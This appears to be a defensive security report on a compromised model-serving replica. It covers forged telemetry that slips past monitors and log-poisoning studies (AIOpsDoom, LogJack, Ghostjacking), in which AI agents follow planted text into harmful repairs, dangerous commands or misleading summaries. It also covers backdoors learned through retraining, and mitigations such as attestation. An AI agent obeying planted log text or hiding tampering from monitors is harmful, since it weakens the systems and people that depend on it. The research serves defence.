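For the agency, p is 0.3.

| | One replica | Whole service |
|---|---|---|
| Applications a day (n) | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected approvals | 15,000 | 300,000 |
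| Standard deviation | √10,500 ≈ 102 | √210,000 ≈ 458 |
| Size of 500 extra approvals | 4.9 standard deviations | 1.1 standard deviations |
| Chance that an alarm set at 3 standard deviations goes off that day | 97% | 3% |

The service has 20 times as many applications as the replica, so the random variation in its total is √20, or about 4.5, times as large. Both totals include the same number of false approvals, which makes them much harder to detect in the service's total.

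Watching 20 replicas separately produces more false alarms than watching their total. With the alarm threshold at three standard deviations, chance alone would trigger a false alarm about every 19 days. Raising the threshold to four would reduce this to about one every two years, and the agency would still have an 81% chance of noticing the compromised replica on any given day.

If the true approval rate were constant, the service's total would reveal the change after eight days, when the 4,000 extra approvals would equal 3.1 standard deviations. Detection takes longer in practice because real approval rates vary. If the mix of applicants makes the rate vary by 0.2 percentage points from day to day, the standard deviation of the service's daily total rises to about 2,050, and the same alarm would take about five months. The agency can avoid most of this problem by comparing each replica with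 the average of the other 19. All 20 receive the same mix of applicants, so the shared variation cancels out and the compromised replica is 4.8 standard deviations above the rest.

All of this assumes accurate counts. A careless intruder might report exactly 15,000 approvals every day, but a genuine replica would reach that number only about once in 257 days, so several such days in a row would be suspicious.

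A better forgery reports the decisions that the replica should have made. The server runs the model normally, logs and counts the model's answer, and only then changes the answer before returning it. The reported total is the one an unaltered replica would have produced, with the right average and daily variation, so no statistical test of that total can find the tampering.

Comparing the replica's approval count with the gateway's can reveal the falsification. The gateway counts 15,500 approvals for the same 50,000 applications, while the replica reports about 15,000. Both components counted the same decisions, so the totals should match, with no sampling variation. In practice, timeouts and retries will cause a few mismatches, but not 500 refusals that reached applicants as approvals. If both records include the same identifier for each application, the agency can list the affected cases.

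An accurate count therefore stands out, and a false one doesn't match the gateway's record. An intruder who reports accurate counts can still avoid both checks by adding 500 false refusals or spreading the false approvals across all 20 replicas.

### Monitors made for machine learning

Drift monitors often use a general statistic instead of the binomial calculation. A common one is the population stability index, which compares the share of cases in each category with a baseline:

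PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

When the compromised replica's approval rate rises from 30% to 31%, the index is about 0.0005. Many teams investigate only when it reaches 0.1, which would require the replica to approve about 45% of applications, or about 7,600 extra a day. The index ignores the number of applications, so a one-point change produces the same value in 50,000 decisions as in 500. An agency that relied on the index would miss the 500 extra approvals even if the replica reported them accurately.

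The table shows what happens to the usual monitors when the replica supplies forged data, and which alternative sources would still work.

| Monitor | Result when the replica forges its data | Source outside the replica |
|---|---|---|
| Drift in decisions | Normal | Answers recorded at the gateway |
| Drift in applications | Normal | Requests recorded at the gateway |
| Confidence scores | Normal | None in the live service |
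| Accuracy against delayed labels | Normal | Payment records and audit findings |
| Safety-filter counts | Normal | A filter that runs at the gateway |

Measuring drift in the applications is easy at the gateway, but it would not reveal this attack because the applications have not changed. It would help more against someone who sent large numbers of unusual requests.

Confidence scores, the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, are the hardest to check because only the inference server calculates them. If the model was 98% confident in a refusal, the intruder can send an approval and log the refusal with its genuine score, which leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. Recording the scores at the gateway would not help, since they still come from the replica. Monitoring the scores is more useful when a memory fault has changed a weight and the serving software is unaltered, because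 the server then reports the damaged model's real scores, which may shift noticeably.

Delayed labels are correct answers that arrive later. Caseworkers might audit some of the agency's decisions after a month and establish who was eligible. Their findings come from outside the runtime, but calculating accuracy also requires the original decisions. If those come from the replica's log, the 500 false approvals appear as correct refusals. The auditors also cannot select any of the 500 if they draw their sample from the approvals in that log.

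If they instead sample 1% of the people who were paid, they review about 3,005 payments for each day, of which about five are false approvals from the compromised replica. If 5% of ordinary approvals are also wrong, they should expect about 150 errors with a standard deviation of 12, so five more would not noticeably change the accuracy figure. Comparing payments with the log works much better, because all 500 applicants received money although the log lists them as refused. The agency can find them immediately, without waiting for an audit.

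A safety filter blocks inputs or outputs that break a rule. The agency might use one to stop applications that contain hidden instructions to the model. If the filter runs inside the replica, an intruder can skip it for chosen applications and keep reporting the usual number of blocks, so that no sudden drop to zero attracts attention. A filter at the gateway would still work, as long as the replica could not change the filter's rules.

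A monitor that examines only a model's answers may detect an intrusion late, even if the monitor itself has not been compromised. Hirschberg points out that the Triton flaws let an attacker take over the server through requests in a valid format, without causing an unusual delay or loss of accuracy. The intruder might not change an answer until weeks later, and the monitor would have nothing to detect before then.

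### Entries in ATT&CK and ATLAS

Security teams often label incidents with entry numbers from standard catalogues, such as MITRE's ATT&CK, so that others can search for similar cases. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists version 20, released on 13 October, as the current version of ATT&CK. In April, version 19 split the category "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment", according to MITRE. The entry for disabling or modifying tools got its current number that month, so older guides may use a different one.

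MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) is a separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and its July 2026 edition contains some entries that fit.

| Operation | ATT&CK | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress | T1685, Disable or Modify Tools; T1685.002 for cloud logs and T1685.004 for the Linux audit log | AML.T0092, Manipulate User LLM Chat History, if the intruder deletes messages |
| Alter | T1565.001, .002 and .003, Data Manipulation, for stored, transmitted and displayed data | AML.T0092, if the intruder edits messages |
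| Invent | T1565.001, if the intruder inserts records; T1685.003, Modify or Spoof Tool UI | AML.T0092, if the intruder creates conversations |
| Bury | T1565.001, if the intruder inserts records in bulk | AML.T0046, Spamming AI System with Chaff Data |

Some of these entries match only loosely. MITRE's *Stored Data Manipulation* covers inserting, deleting or changing data to hide activity, so one entry can describe several operations. The entry for spoofed interfaces covers security tools that falsely appear to be working, which is similar to a false health reply but not identical. In ATLAS, the chat-history entry covers a user's conversations, not a server's logs. The chaff entry covers floods of data that waste analysts' time, and MITRE rates it only as "feasible", the lowest of the catalogue's three ratings.

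ATLAS covers the changed answers under AML.T0018, Manipulate AI Model, which includes altered weights and added processing steps. In July 2026 it added AML.T0018.003 for changes to prompt templates and similar logic. A full description of the agency's incident would therefore use an ATLAS ID for the decisions and an ATT&CK ID for the records.

### Documented cases

Intruders often interfere with logs, most simply by turning them off. Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage group known for breaking into telephone networks, disabled logging and stopped devices from sending their logs to a central store. In a campaign against Ivanti's remote-access devices, which MITRE calls Cutting Edge, the intruders disabled logging and also edited the list of files that a built-in integrity checker would skip, so the checker could run normally without examining the files they had changed. An intruder could use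 a similar method against the agency by adding a malicious extension to the list of permitted ones.

The closest parallel to the agency's problem comes from banking. APT38, a North Korean group that steals from banks, sent fraudulent payment instructions over SWIFT, the network that banks use for international transfers. It then tampered with the records that staff would use to check those payments. According to MITRE, one of its programs altered SWIFT messages on their way to a printer, and a related program removed traces of the fraudulent transactions from PDF files when someone opened them.

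MITRE says that altering data in a complex system usually takes special expertise and a long time spent gathering information. That may help explain why it lists far more examples of disabled tools than of altered data. An intruder in an inference server might need less preparation, because vLLM's code is public and a count of approvals is easy to change.

These cases show that intruders falsify records when they have a reason to, but none involved a machine-learning service, so they do not show how often this happens to models in production. The nearest case in an AI application is the RAGFlow intrusion, where the added code suppressed its own errors while it stole keys. Hirschberg also describes ShadowRay 2.0, a campaign against clusters that run Ray, a system for spreading AI work over many machines. Many of those clusters also run vLLM. The attackers used the clusters for mining, data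 theft and attacks on other sites, but Hirschberg's account does not mention false telemetry.

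## What false telemetry does to the systems that act on it

Software that acts on telemetry can respond to a false record by making a repair, producing a new model or changing the number of replicas before anyone has seen the record and had a chance to question it.

Even a simple scaling rule is vulnerable to false telemetry. Suppose the agency's orchestrator adjusts the number of replicas to keep the average queue at 10 applications, and each of its 20 replicas has a queue of 10. If a compromised replica reports a queue of 210, the average rises to 20 and the orchestrator starts 20 more replicas, which doubles the agency's computing bill. If the intruder has also replaced the image in the registry, the new replicas may start from the altered version. Scaling on the gateway's request count is safer, because the replica's false report would not change that count.

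Unlike a scaling rule, an AIOps agent may be able to install software, change settings and run commands on the host.

### How AIOpsDoom misled repair agents

In work for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Pasquini and colleagues built AIOpsDoom, a program that tests whether an outsider can steer an AIOps agent just by sending requests. It works in three steps:

1. A crawler explores the application and lists the addresses and fields that accept input.
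2. A fuzzer, which sends deliberately faulty requests, puts a misleading message into those fields. Some of the resulting errors reach the logs or traces with the message inside them.
3. The errors set off an alert. The agent investigates, reads the records and proposes a repair.

The message gives a cause for the errors and recommends a repair that would weaken the system. One message attributed missing-page errors to an encryption problem in the web server and recommended upgrading the server from a package source chosen by the attacker. The agent accepted this explanation, even though an encryption problem would not normally cause missing-page errors. The message presented the upgrade as an easy way to finish the agent's existing task, without telling the agent to abandon it.

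The researchers attacked three test applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel-booking service. They used two agent designs, ReAct and Flash, each with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker wanted the agent to make one of three harmful repairs: adding a malicious package source, returning to a software version with known flaws, or weakening a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 trials. The applications had no real fault. The attacker's own requests set off the alert by causing more than 100 errors in a minute.

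The agent proposed the attacker's repair in 90% of trials. Another language model judged whether the agent's repair matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgements they checked by hand.

| What varied | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, online shop 92%, hotel booking 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
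| Harmful repair | Older version 93%, package source 88%, weaker setting 88% |

The hotel service was the hardest target because the attacker could reach only its traces, which recorded just the URL from each request. URL encoding often garbled the attacker's message.

Standard prompt injection, in which text tries to replace a model's instructions with the attacker's, never worked. The researchers tried ten well-known versions on the social network with GPT-4o and ReAct, the easiest combination for the attacker. The agent recognised an attack in 54% of these trials, ignored the text in 43%, and ran out of time in the rest. An operator who tests an agent only with such phrases could wrongly conclude that it is safe. Detectors trained on prompt injection also did poorly against AIOpsDoom's messages. Two missed all of them, and another caught 15%.

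Turning off the alert does not prevent the attack, which still succeeded in 11 of 15 trials when the Flash agent, using GPT-4.1, ran on a schedule instead.

An attacker who can only send requests could therefore gain much more access through the agent. In the agency's case, an applicant could submit a faulty application that causes an error and contains a false explanation for it. If the agent responded by rolling the inference server back to a version with a known flaw, the applicant could use that flaw to enter the serving process.

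### Tests on newer models

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models in April 2026, most of them newer than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on 32 misleading records in cloud logs, error reports and build output. Each record contained a harmful command, often presented as an official fix with an invented procedure number. Shah ran every record five times on each model and intercepted the commands so that none took effect. The agent's instructions allowed it to fix problems in one set of trials, and in another told it to report its findings without executing any fixes.

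| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Ran the planted command when told not to execute fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% |
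| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The choice of model matters, but even the model with the best result was not immune. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but it ran other dangerous commands in 19.4% of trials on misleading logs, compared with none in 50 trials on harmless logs. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands in 15.6% of trials on misleading logs and 18% on harmless ones, so the planted text may not explain its dangerous commands. Llama ran dangerous commands in 44% of the harmless trials, which would make it a risky repair agent even without an attacker. Shah identified dangerous commands by pattern matching and did not validate the method, so some of the commands counted as dangerous may have been reasonable repairs.

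GPT-4o's 52.5% is not directly comparable with its 96% against AIOpsDoom, because Shah counted only exact copies of the planted command, while Pasquini and colleagues counted any proposal with the same meaning. The major developers have released newer models since April, which may resist such attacks better.

Microsoft's security filter detected only one of the 32 records and Google's detected none, although both detected the same text when Shah presented it outside a log. Detecting an attack did not always prevent harm. Gemini removed a suspicious web address from one planted command and then tried to run the rest, which would have changed a production setting.

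The problem also affects commercial products. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, the security company Tenet used planted error logs to steer agents connected to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry. Tenet demonstrated the attack at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* explains that a firewall can block a request and still pass the planted text to the agent through the record of that request. *Log poisoning in AI agents* (Kerkhofs, 2026) describes a flaw that let outsiders write nearly 15 KB of text into the logs of OpenClaw, an AI assistant with access to email and cloud accounts.

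### What a compromised container adds

An outsider controls only a few fields in a record, and text planted there often looks out of place. Pasquini and colleagues think this is why GPT-4.1 rejected it more often than GPT-4o did. An intruder who controls a container can write a complete record in the correct format, with metrics and traces that agree with it. The intruder can also respond to what the agent does, for example by stopping the false errors after the agent carries out the harmful repair, so that the repair appears to have worked.

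A cleared alert is weak evidence of a successful repair, even without an intruder. *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark for repair agents, points out that in 8 of 18 repair problems in an earlier benchmark, repeatedly restarting containers could clear the alert without fixing the fault. SREGym checks the state of the running system instead. The agency should likewise use the gateway's measurements to confirm a repair, because a compromised replica can clear its own alerts.

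Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021) studied attackers with this kind of access earlier, in *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense*, but used a different type of defender. They trained a program by trial and error to isolate compromised machines or move them to a decoy network. The program received counts of events and failures from each of 10 simulated machines. The attacker had high privileges in the containers it had compromised and could replace real programs with fake ones so that normal operations failed.

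In a study by Molina-Markham and colleagues, the defender learned to lead the attacker to a decoy during an ordinary attempt to steal a file. When the attacker mixed in normal-looking actions to distort the counts, the same training method failed to produce a useful defence, and the attacker usually got the file. The researchers assumed that the attacker could not edit the logs directly because cryptography can protect them, but cryptography would not stop a compromised replica from writing false logs.

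Burbano, in *WIP*, analyses an attacker who has partly compromised an automated defence and uses that access to steer it. According to Pasquini and colleagues, this attacker can create or change logs and alerts at will, which is close to what an intruder in one of the agency's replicas could do. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a weaker attacker, who controls some machines but can alter only part of the historical logs. That assumption fits a single compromised replica, which writes about 5% of the replicas' records, but not a poisoned image that runs in all 20.

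None of these studies measured how often a language-model agent follows false records from a compromised container. An intruder in the container can probably mislead the agent at least as often as an outsider can, because the intruder can use the same messages and also write records that support them.

If the metrics database accepts data under another replica's name, the intruder could also make the agency's healthy replicas appear to be failing. If the agent then removed four of them, the remaining 16 replicas would share the traffic, and the compromised one would handle 62,500 applications a day instead of 50,000. The chance of an application with the intruder's trigger phrase reaching it would rise from 1 in 20 to 1 in 16.

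### Security analysts that read hostile logs

Security teams also use language models to sort and summarise suspicious events. A misleading record can cause the model to report that no action is needed. An attacker can include the misleading text in the same request as the attack.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested GPT-4o mini as a security analyst. They added four kinds of text to records of attacks: direct orders to ignore instructions, false claims of authority, imitations of the log's own structure, and text made to look encoded. They tested each kind on three tasks (labelling an event, summarising it and recommending a response) and at four levels of protection, which made 48 conditions. Each condition had 120 malicious logs and 80 harmless ones. The table shows the most effective text for each task.

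| Task | Most effective text without protection | Success without protection | Success when the model had to choose from fixed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label the event | False claim of authority | 68% | 33% |
| Summarise the event | Imitation of the log's structure | 96% | 38% |
| Recommend a response | Imitation of the log's structure | 39% | 10% |

Averaged over all tasks and kinds of text, the attack success rate fell from 26.6% without protection to 11.8% with fixed outputs. More protection did not always help. In the labelling task, marking the log fields as untrusted data cut the success rate of false claims of authority from 68% to 15%, but adding fixed outputs raised it to 33%.

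Summaries are particularly risky because they can mislead without containing an obvious error. The successful summaries in the table left out the attack, softened its description or stated that no action was needed. None of them labeled the event "benign", so a check for wrong labels would have missed them all. If the agency's staff read only a daily summary, they might never learn that there was an attack to investigate.

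These percentages come from synthetic logs and one small, old model. Real logging systems cut and rewrite fields, which could make an attack easier or harder. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC* examines which attacker-written fields survive this process in a real company's system. Results from one generation of models may also fail to apply to the next. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst from earlier findings, and it predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time in the unprotected labelling task, but they never succeeded against the real model.

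### Feedback loops and retraining

False telemetry can have lasting effects when software learns from it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that recommends software libraries based on how often code using them runs successfully. An attacker falsifies the records so that secure libraries appear to fail and a malicious one appears to succeed. The assistant then recommends the malicious library to other users.

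A hypothetical example shows how false telemetry could lead an assistant to keep recommending a malicious library. Suppose a genuine library has a recorded success rate of 95% over 10,000 runs, and an attacker invents 1,000 successful runs for the malicious one. The malicious library now has a recorded rate of 100%, so the assistant starts to recommend it. If it does its advertised job while secretly stealing data, users' programs will run normally and produce genuine success records, so the attacker can stop inventing them.

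If one of the agency's engineers followed such a recommendation, the library could end up in the image for all 20 replicas. Pinning would not help, because the malicious package would be the one the engineer meant to install. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking whether a single source supplies an unusually large share of the results, which could expose the first 1,000 records. This check would be much less useful once thousands of real users were contributing.

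Retraining can create a similar loop. Suppose the agency retrains its model every month on 30 million logged decisions. With 500 false approvals a day, 15,000 of those decisions, or 0.05%, are wrong. They become training examples if the replica logs the approvals that applicants received. If it hides them by logging the refusals that the unaltered model would have given, the training data remain correct.

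Using the gateway's records would not solve this problem, because the gateway accurately records the false approvals. The agency needs decisions that someone has checked independently, such as those that caseworkers have audited. This would give it far fewer examples, about 90,000 a month if it audited 1% of payments, and it would have to audit some refusals as well.

False approvals scattered at random would probably have little effect on the new model. A trigger phrase is more dangerous because the model can learn to associate it with approval. If all 20 replicas approve every application that contains the phrase, the month's data include 15,000 consistent examples. If only one replica is compromised, the other 19 handle 95% of those applications. Assuming the correct decision is to refuse them all, the new model learns from these examples to refuse. The intruder could outweigh them only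 by adding invented applications to the log, which a comparison with the gateway would expose.

A model that learned the phrase would contain a backdoor in its approved weights. Every replica would load those weights, their fingerprint would be correct, and the backdoor would remain after the intruder's code was removed. The new model's false approvals would also enter the next month's training data. Recovering from an incident includes finding and removing contaminated data. The agency can reduce the risk by requiring a person to approve each new model before release.

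Zhang and colleagues describe a similar attack on automated fine-tuning, in which poisoned examples teach an agent to skip its safety filters when certain keywords appear, and the update goes live without review. They recommend recording who submitted each update and looking for unusually large or concentrated changes in the weights. Checking the weights could catch a crude change but might miss a backdoor learned through normal training.

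### Removing user text with AIOpsShield

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which removes users' text from telemetry before the agent reads it. Before deployment, it sends requests containing a unique marker to every input it can find, then searches the telemetry for that marker. For each kind of record in which the marker appears, it creates a template that identifies the user-supplied fields. When the agent requests telemetry, AIOpsShield replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels such as "User 12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still link several errors to one user. Engineers can still read the original records.

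The defence needed 84 templates for the social network, 132 for the shop and 12 for the hotel service. None of the attacks succeeded when the researchers repeated them with the defence in place.

They also measured whether AIOpsShield made the agent worse at repairing real faults. The Flash agent with GPT-4.1 attempted 12 tasks three times each, succeeding in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. That is too few runs to rule out a small loss, and the loss may be larger for a language-model service. If unusual text in an application crashes one of the agency's replicas, an agent that cannot see the text will have trouble finding the cause.

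AIOpsShield works only if its templates cover every field that an outsider can fill. Setup may miss an input, and some records have too little structure for a template. Cloud providers' records need similar treatment, because they can include file names and other text chosen by an attacker. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, recommend separating such text from the fields that the provider fills in, and marking it as data before a model reads it. They acknowledge that their prototype does not yet do this.

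This approach cannot protect the agent when the component writing the record is compromised, because it treats everything outside the user-supplied fields as trustworthy. An intruder in the serving process can put a false explanation in the part of a log line that the server normally writes. The agency could block lines that match no known template, but it would then have to update the templates with every software release. A false number, such as a queue length of 210, would still get through because it contains no user text to remove and its format is correct.

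### Human approval and limits on repairs

An operator can also restrict what the agent may do, whatever it concludes from the telemetry. Shah recommends giving an agent only the tools it needs, requiring a person to approve changes, and checking each proposed command against fixed rules. An agent that can only read logs cannot install a malicious package. Restricting an agent's tools is safer than instructing it not to make changes, since Llama still ran planted commands in 30% of trials after such an instruction.

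False telemetry can also mislead the people who approve an agent's actions. In one AIOpsDoom trial, the agent looked up the exact version of the web server and added it to the attacker's false explanation. This accurate detail, which an outsider was unlikely to know, would have made the proposal more convincing to a reviewer. The agency should therefore show reviewers the original records and the gateway's measurements alongside the agent's explanation.

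Requiring approval for every repair would remove much of the benefit of automation, and busy staff might start approving proposals without reading them. The agency could let the agent make limited, reversible repairs on its own and require approval only for changes with lasting effects. The limits below are examples for a service with 20 replicas.

| Repair | What the agent may do | Independent check |
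|---|---|---|
| Replace a replica from the approved image | Act alone, at most twice an hour | Gateway's error rate for that replica |
| Remove a replica from service | Act alone, with at most two out of service | Gateway's error rate for that replica |
| Add replicas | Act alone, up to 25 in total | Gateway's request count |
| Change a software version, package source or security setting | Propose only | Staff review and the normal release process |
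| Retrain the model | Propose only | Staff approval of the data and the new model |
| Change logging, permissions or these limits | Nothing | None needed |

A separate program should enforce these limits, with credentials that neither the agent nor the replicas can use. Otherwise an attacker who misled the agent could get it to remove the limits.

All three of AIOpsDoom's harmful repairs would then need staff approval. A compromised replica could still trigger unnecessary repairs by reporting false errors, but checks at the gateway would stop most of them, and the agency would never lose more than a few replicas at a time.

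## Verifying what is running with signatures and attestation

Replacing a suspect replica helps only if the new one starts from the image the agency approved and keeps running it. Signatures let the agency check the stored image and model files. Attestation, a signed hardware report of what software a machine has loaded, lets another machine check a replica that has already started.

### Signing images and model files

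A digital signature shows that someone with a particular private key approved a file's exact contents. The signing tool computes a hash, a short value that changes if any byte of the file changes, and signs the hash. A container image already has a hash that covers its layers and settings. A model artifact may contain dozens of files, so the tool first writes a manifest. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the manifest lists each file's path and hash, which lets one signature cover the whole set.

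The Open Source Security Foundation announced a common specification for model signatures in June 2025, with contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft and other companies (OpenSSF, 2025). HiddenLayer, an AI-security company, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it. The specification works with any model format, but a signature protects only the files listed in its manifest. If the agency keeps its prompt template in a live configuration store, someone could change the template without invalidating the signature. The agency should therefore store the template with the weights and sign them together.

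The signer can use a private key or an identity. With Sigstore, an open-source signing project, the signer logs in through an identity provider and has no long-lived key to protect. Anyone can produce a valid signature under their own name, so the verifier must specify the expected identity and provider, as the example in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* does. OpenSSF notes that different teams usually train and deploy a model. The agency should check the developer's signature when it downloads a model, then add its own after testing and approving the complete set of files.

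A signature doesn't show that the contents are safe, since the malicious LiteLLM release in October had a valid one.

The agency can check signatures at several points, and each check misses whatever happens after it.

| When the check runs | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Before the orchestrator starts a container | An altered image in the registry | Changes to the running container |
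| Before the inference server loads the model | Altered weights, tokenizer or template | A change during or after loading |
| At intervals while the replica runs | Files that someone changed later | Changes made only in memory |

Checking the weights before loading isn't enough, because a malicious library can change them on their way into memory, as in the subnet-replacement attack by Qi and colleagues. The server could hash the weights again after loading them, but any check a replica runs on itself is another self-report, and the library runs in the same process and could supply the expected hash.

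### How attestation works

In attestation, a separate machine decides whether to trust a system, based on evidence that the system's processor signs. *RFC 9334*, from the internet standards body IETF, defines the roles in this process.

| Role in RFC 9334 | Meaning | In the agency's service |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The replica's virtual machine and its processor |
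| Evidence | Information the Attester supplies | The signed hardware report |
| Verifier | Judges the evidence against a policy | A small service on a separate machine |
| Attestation Result | The Verifier's conclusion | Pass or fail |
| Relying Party | Decides whether to trust the Attester | The key service and the gateway |

When a replica starts, the process has five steps:

1. Each stage of the software hashes the next stage before running it, and the hardware adds that hash to a protected value. This is measured boot.
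2. The Verifier sends the replica a new random number, called a challenge.
3. The replica passes the challenge to the processor's security hardware, which returns a signed report containing the challenge, the measurements and the firmware version.
4. The Verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and confirms that the challenge is the one it sent. It then compares the measurements and firmware version with the values the agency accepts.
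5. If everything matches, the key service sends the replica the key that decrypts the model's weights.

The protected value in the first step changes according to a fixed rule, in which H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(next stage))

Software can add hashes to this value but cannot set it directly. If an intruder replaces the kernel, the previous stage hashes the false kernel before running it. The false kernel can then add more hashes, but it cannot restore the expected value without breaking the hash function.

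The challenge prevents an intruder from recording a healthy replica's report and sending it again after altering the software.

The firmware version matters because old firmware may contain known flaws. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain how AMD ties its signing keys to the version. The processor starts from a secret unique to the chip and hashes it repeatedly, so that the secret for each version comes from the one above it:

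secret for version n − 1 = H(secret for version n)

Newer firmware versions can compute the older secrets by hashing their own, but older versions cannot reverse the hash to obtain a newer secret. A host that reinstalls flawed firmware therefore shouldn't be able to sign a report as if its firmware were up to date.

Without the key in the last step, an altered replica cannot load the approved weights, but an intruder could still load a different model and use it to answer requests. To prevent this, each replica should create a private key inside its virtual machine and include the hash of the matching public key in its attestation report. The gateway can then refuse any replica that cannot prove it holds that private key.

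The agency's build system must calculate new expected values for every release. During an update, the Verifier must accept both the old and new values. If nobody removes the old values afterwards, an intruder could start a previous release with a known flaw and pass the check.

### What confidential computing hides from the host

Measured boot does not stop an administrator of the host from overwriting a replica's memory after the check. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by protecting a whole virtual machine from the host that runs it. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are two versions of it, and both encrypt the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host does not have. SEV-SNP also keeps a table of each memory page's owner and that owner's permissions.

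*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how confidential computing extends to a GPU. The system encrypts data copied between the processor and the GPU, commands sent to the GPU, and traffic between GPUs. The host also cannot access the weights, prompts and intermediate results in the GPU's memory.

| What the host might target | Ordinary virtual machine | Confidential virtual machine |
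|---|---|---|
| Prompts, answers and weights in memory | Can read and change them | Can do neither |
| Data on the way to the GPU | Can read and change it | Can do neither |
| Size and timing of network messages | Can observe them | Can still observe them |
| Network traffic | Can drop or delay it | Can still drop or delay it |
| Log files stored on the host | Can edit them | Can still edit them |

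The CPU and the GPU produce separate evidence, so the Verifier needs both. Intel describes a joint service with NVIDIA that checks H100 GPUs and TDX together.

### Measured overheads

The slowdown from protection depends heavily on the software and the shape of the requests. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, ran the same models with protection on and off on one machine with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) used a single H100 on Google Cloud in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. The last column shows how many replicas the agency would need to match 20 unprotected ones running at full capacity.

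| Test | Loss of throughput | Replicas needed |
|---|---|---|
| One B200, tuned software | Under 1% | 21 |
| Four B200s, tuned, outputs of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% | 21 |
| Eight B200s, tuned, outputs of 256 tokens | 14.4% | 24 |
| One B200, unmodified software, busiest test | 38.9% | 33 |
| One H100, Mistral-7B | 15.0% | 24 |
| One H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% | 25 |

For the H100, Wang and colleagues give larger gaps, 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide by the slower speed, measured with protection on. They also found that the first token took 21.8% longer with the smaller model and 27.8% longer with the larger one.

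Encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each command that the processor sends to the GPU, so a server that sends 185 commands per output step loses more than 2 milliseconds each time. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the commands once and replaying them as a group. Unmodified software also stalls after each step while the new token returns over the encrypted link.

On several GPUs, most of the remaining overhead comes from traffic between them while they process the prompt. A long answer spreads that overhead over many tokens, but the agency's model processes a whole application and returns a short decision. If each replica needs several GPUs, the agency should expect a loss closer to 14% than to 1.5%. Asad and Grunseid tested ten combinations of prompt and answer length on one GPU with tuned software, and found a median loss of 1.2% and a maximum of 6.5%.

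Confidential mode also removes some telemetry. NVIDIA disables detailed profiling and some timing functions on the GPU because they could leak protected data. Engineers investigating a slow replica would have to rely on measurements from the CPU and on total throughput.

### Apple's and Meta's attested services

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which launched in 2024, runs AI requests that are too demanding for a phone's chip. Apple records the measurement of each production release in a public, append-only log and publishes the software so that outside researchers can inspect it. Before sending a request, the phone checks that the server's attested software appears in the log. It then encrypts the request so that only servers with approved software can read it.

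The servers have no remote login for administrators and no general-purpose logging. They can send out only the types of log entries and metrics that Apple has defined and reviewed in advance. This limits what an intruder could leak through telemetry, but an intruder in the serving process could still put a false number in a permitted metric.

Apple controls the phones, the servers and their chips. An agency with ordinary hardware could copy part of the design by having its gateway do the phone's job and block applications from reaching any replica whose measurement isn't on the approved list.

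Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp, also relies on attestation. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists it among the systems affected by a weakness in attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted connection. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could make a client verify a genuine server and then send its encrypted data to a compromised one. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

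The weakness arises because the protocol checks what software a server runs but not which server it is. The agency's gateway should check both. The agency knows which 20 replicas it runs, so the gateway can require each one to have a valid attestation and a certificate issued for that machine.

### What a matching measurement leaves open

A measurement records what the machine loaded, so it can miss an intruder who takes over approved software without changing it on disk. If someone had exploited the flaw in vLLM's tool parser, the serving process would have run the attacker's code while the replica's measurements stayed the same. Repeating the attestation every hour would not help, because the attacker's code would never pass through measured boot.

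Approved software can also be malicious from the start. If an engineer installed AiSPY as a performance extension and the agency signed the resulting image, the build system would include AiSPY in the expected values. All 20 replicas would pass attestation while the extension changed their answers, so reviewers need to catch malicious code before the agency signs the image.

Some inputs may not be measured at all. Shen and Qin cite BadAML, an attack that uses the tables in which the host describes the machine's hardware to the virtual machine. These tables can contain small programs, and the start-up measurement does not cover them. A hostile host can use them to run code in the virtual machine's kernel.

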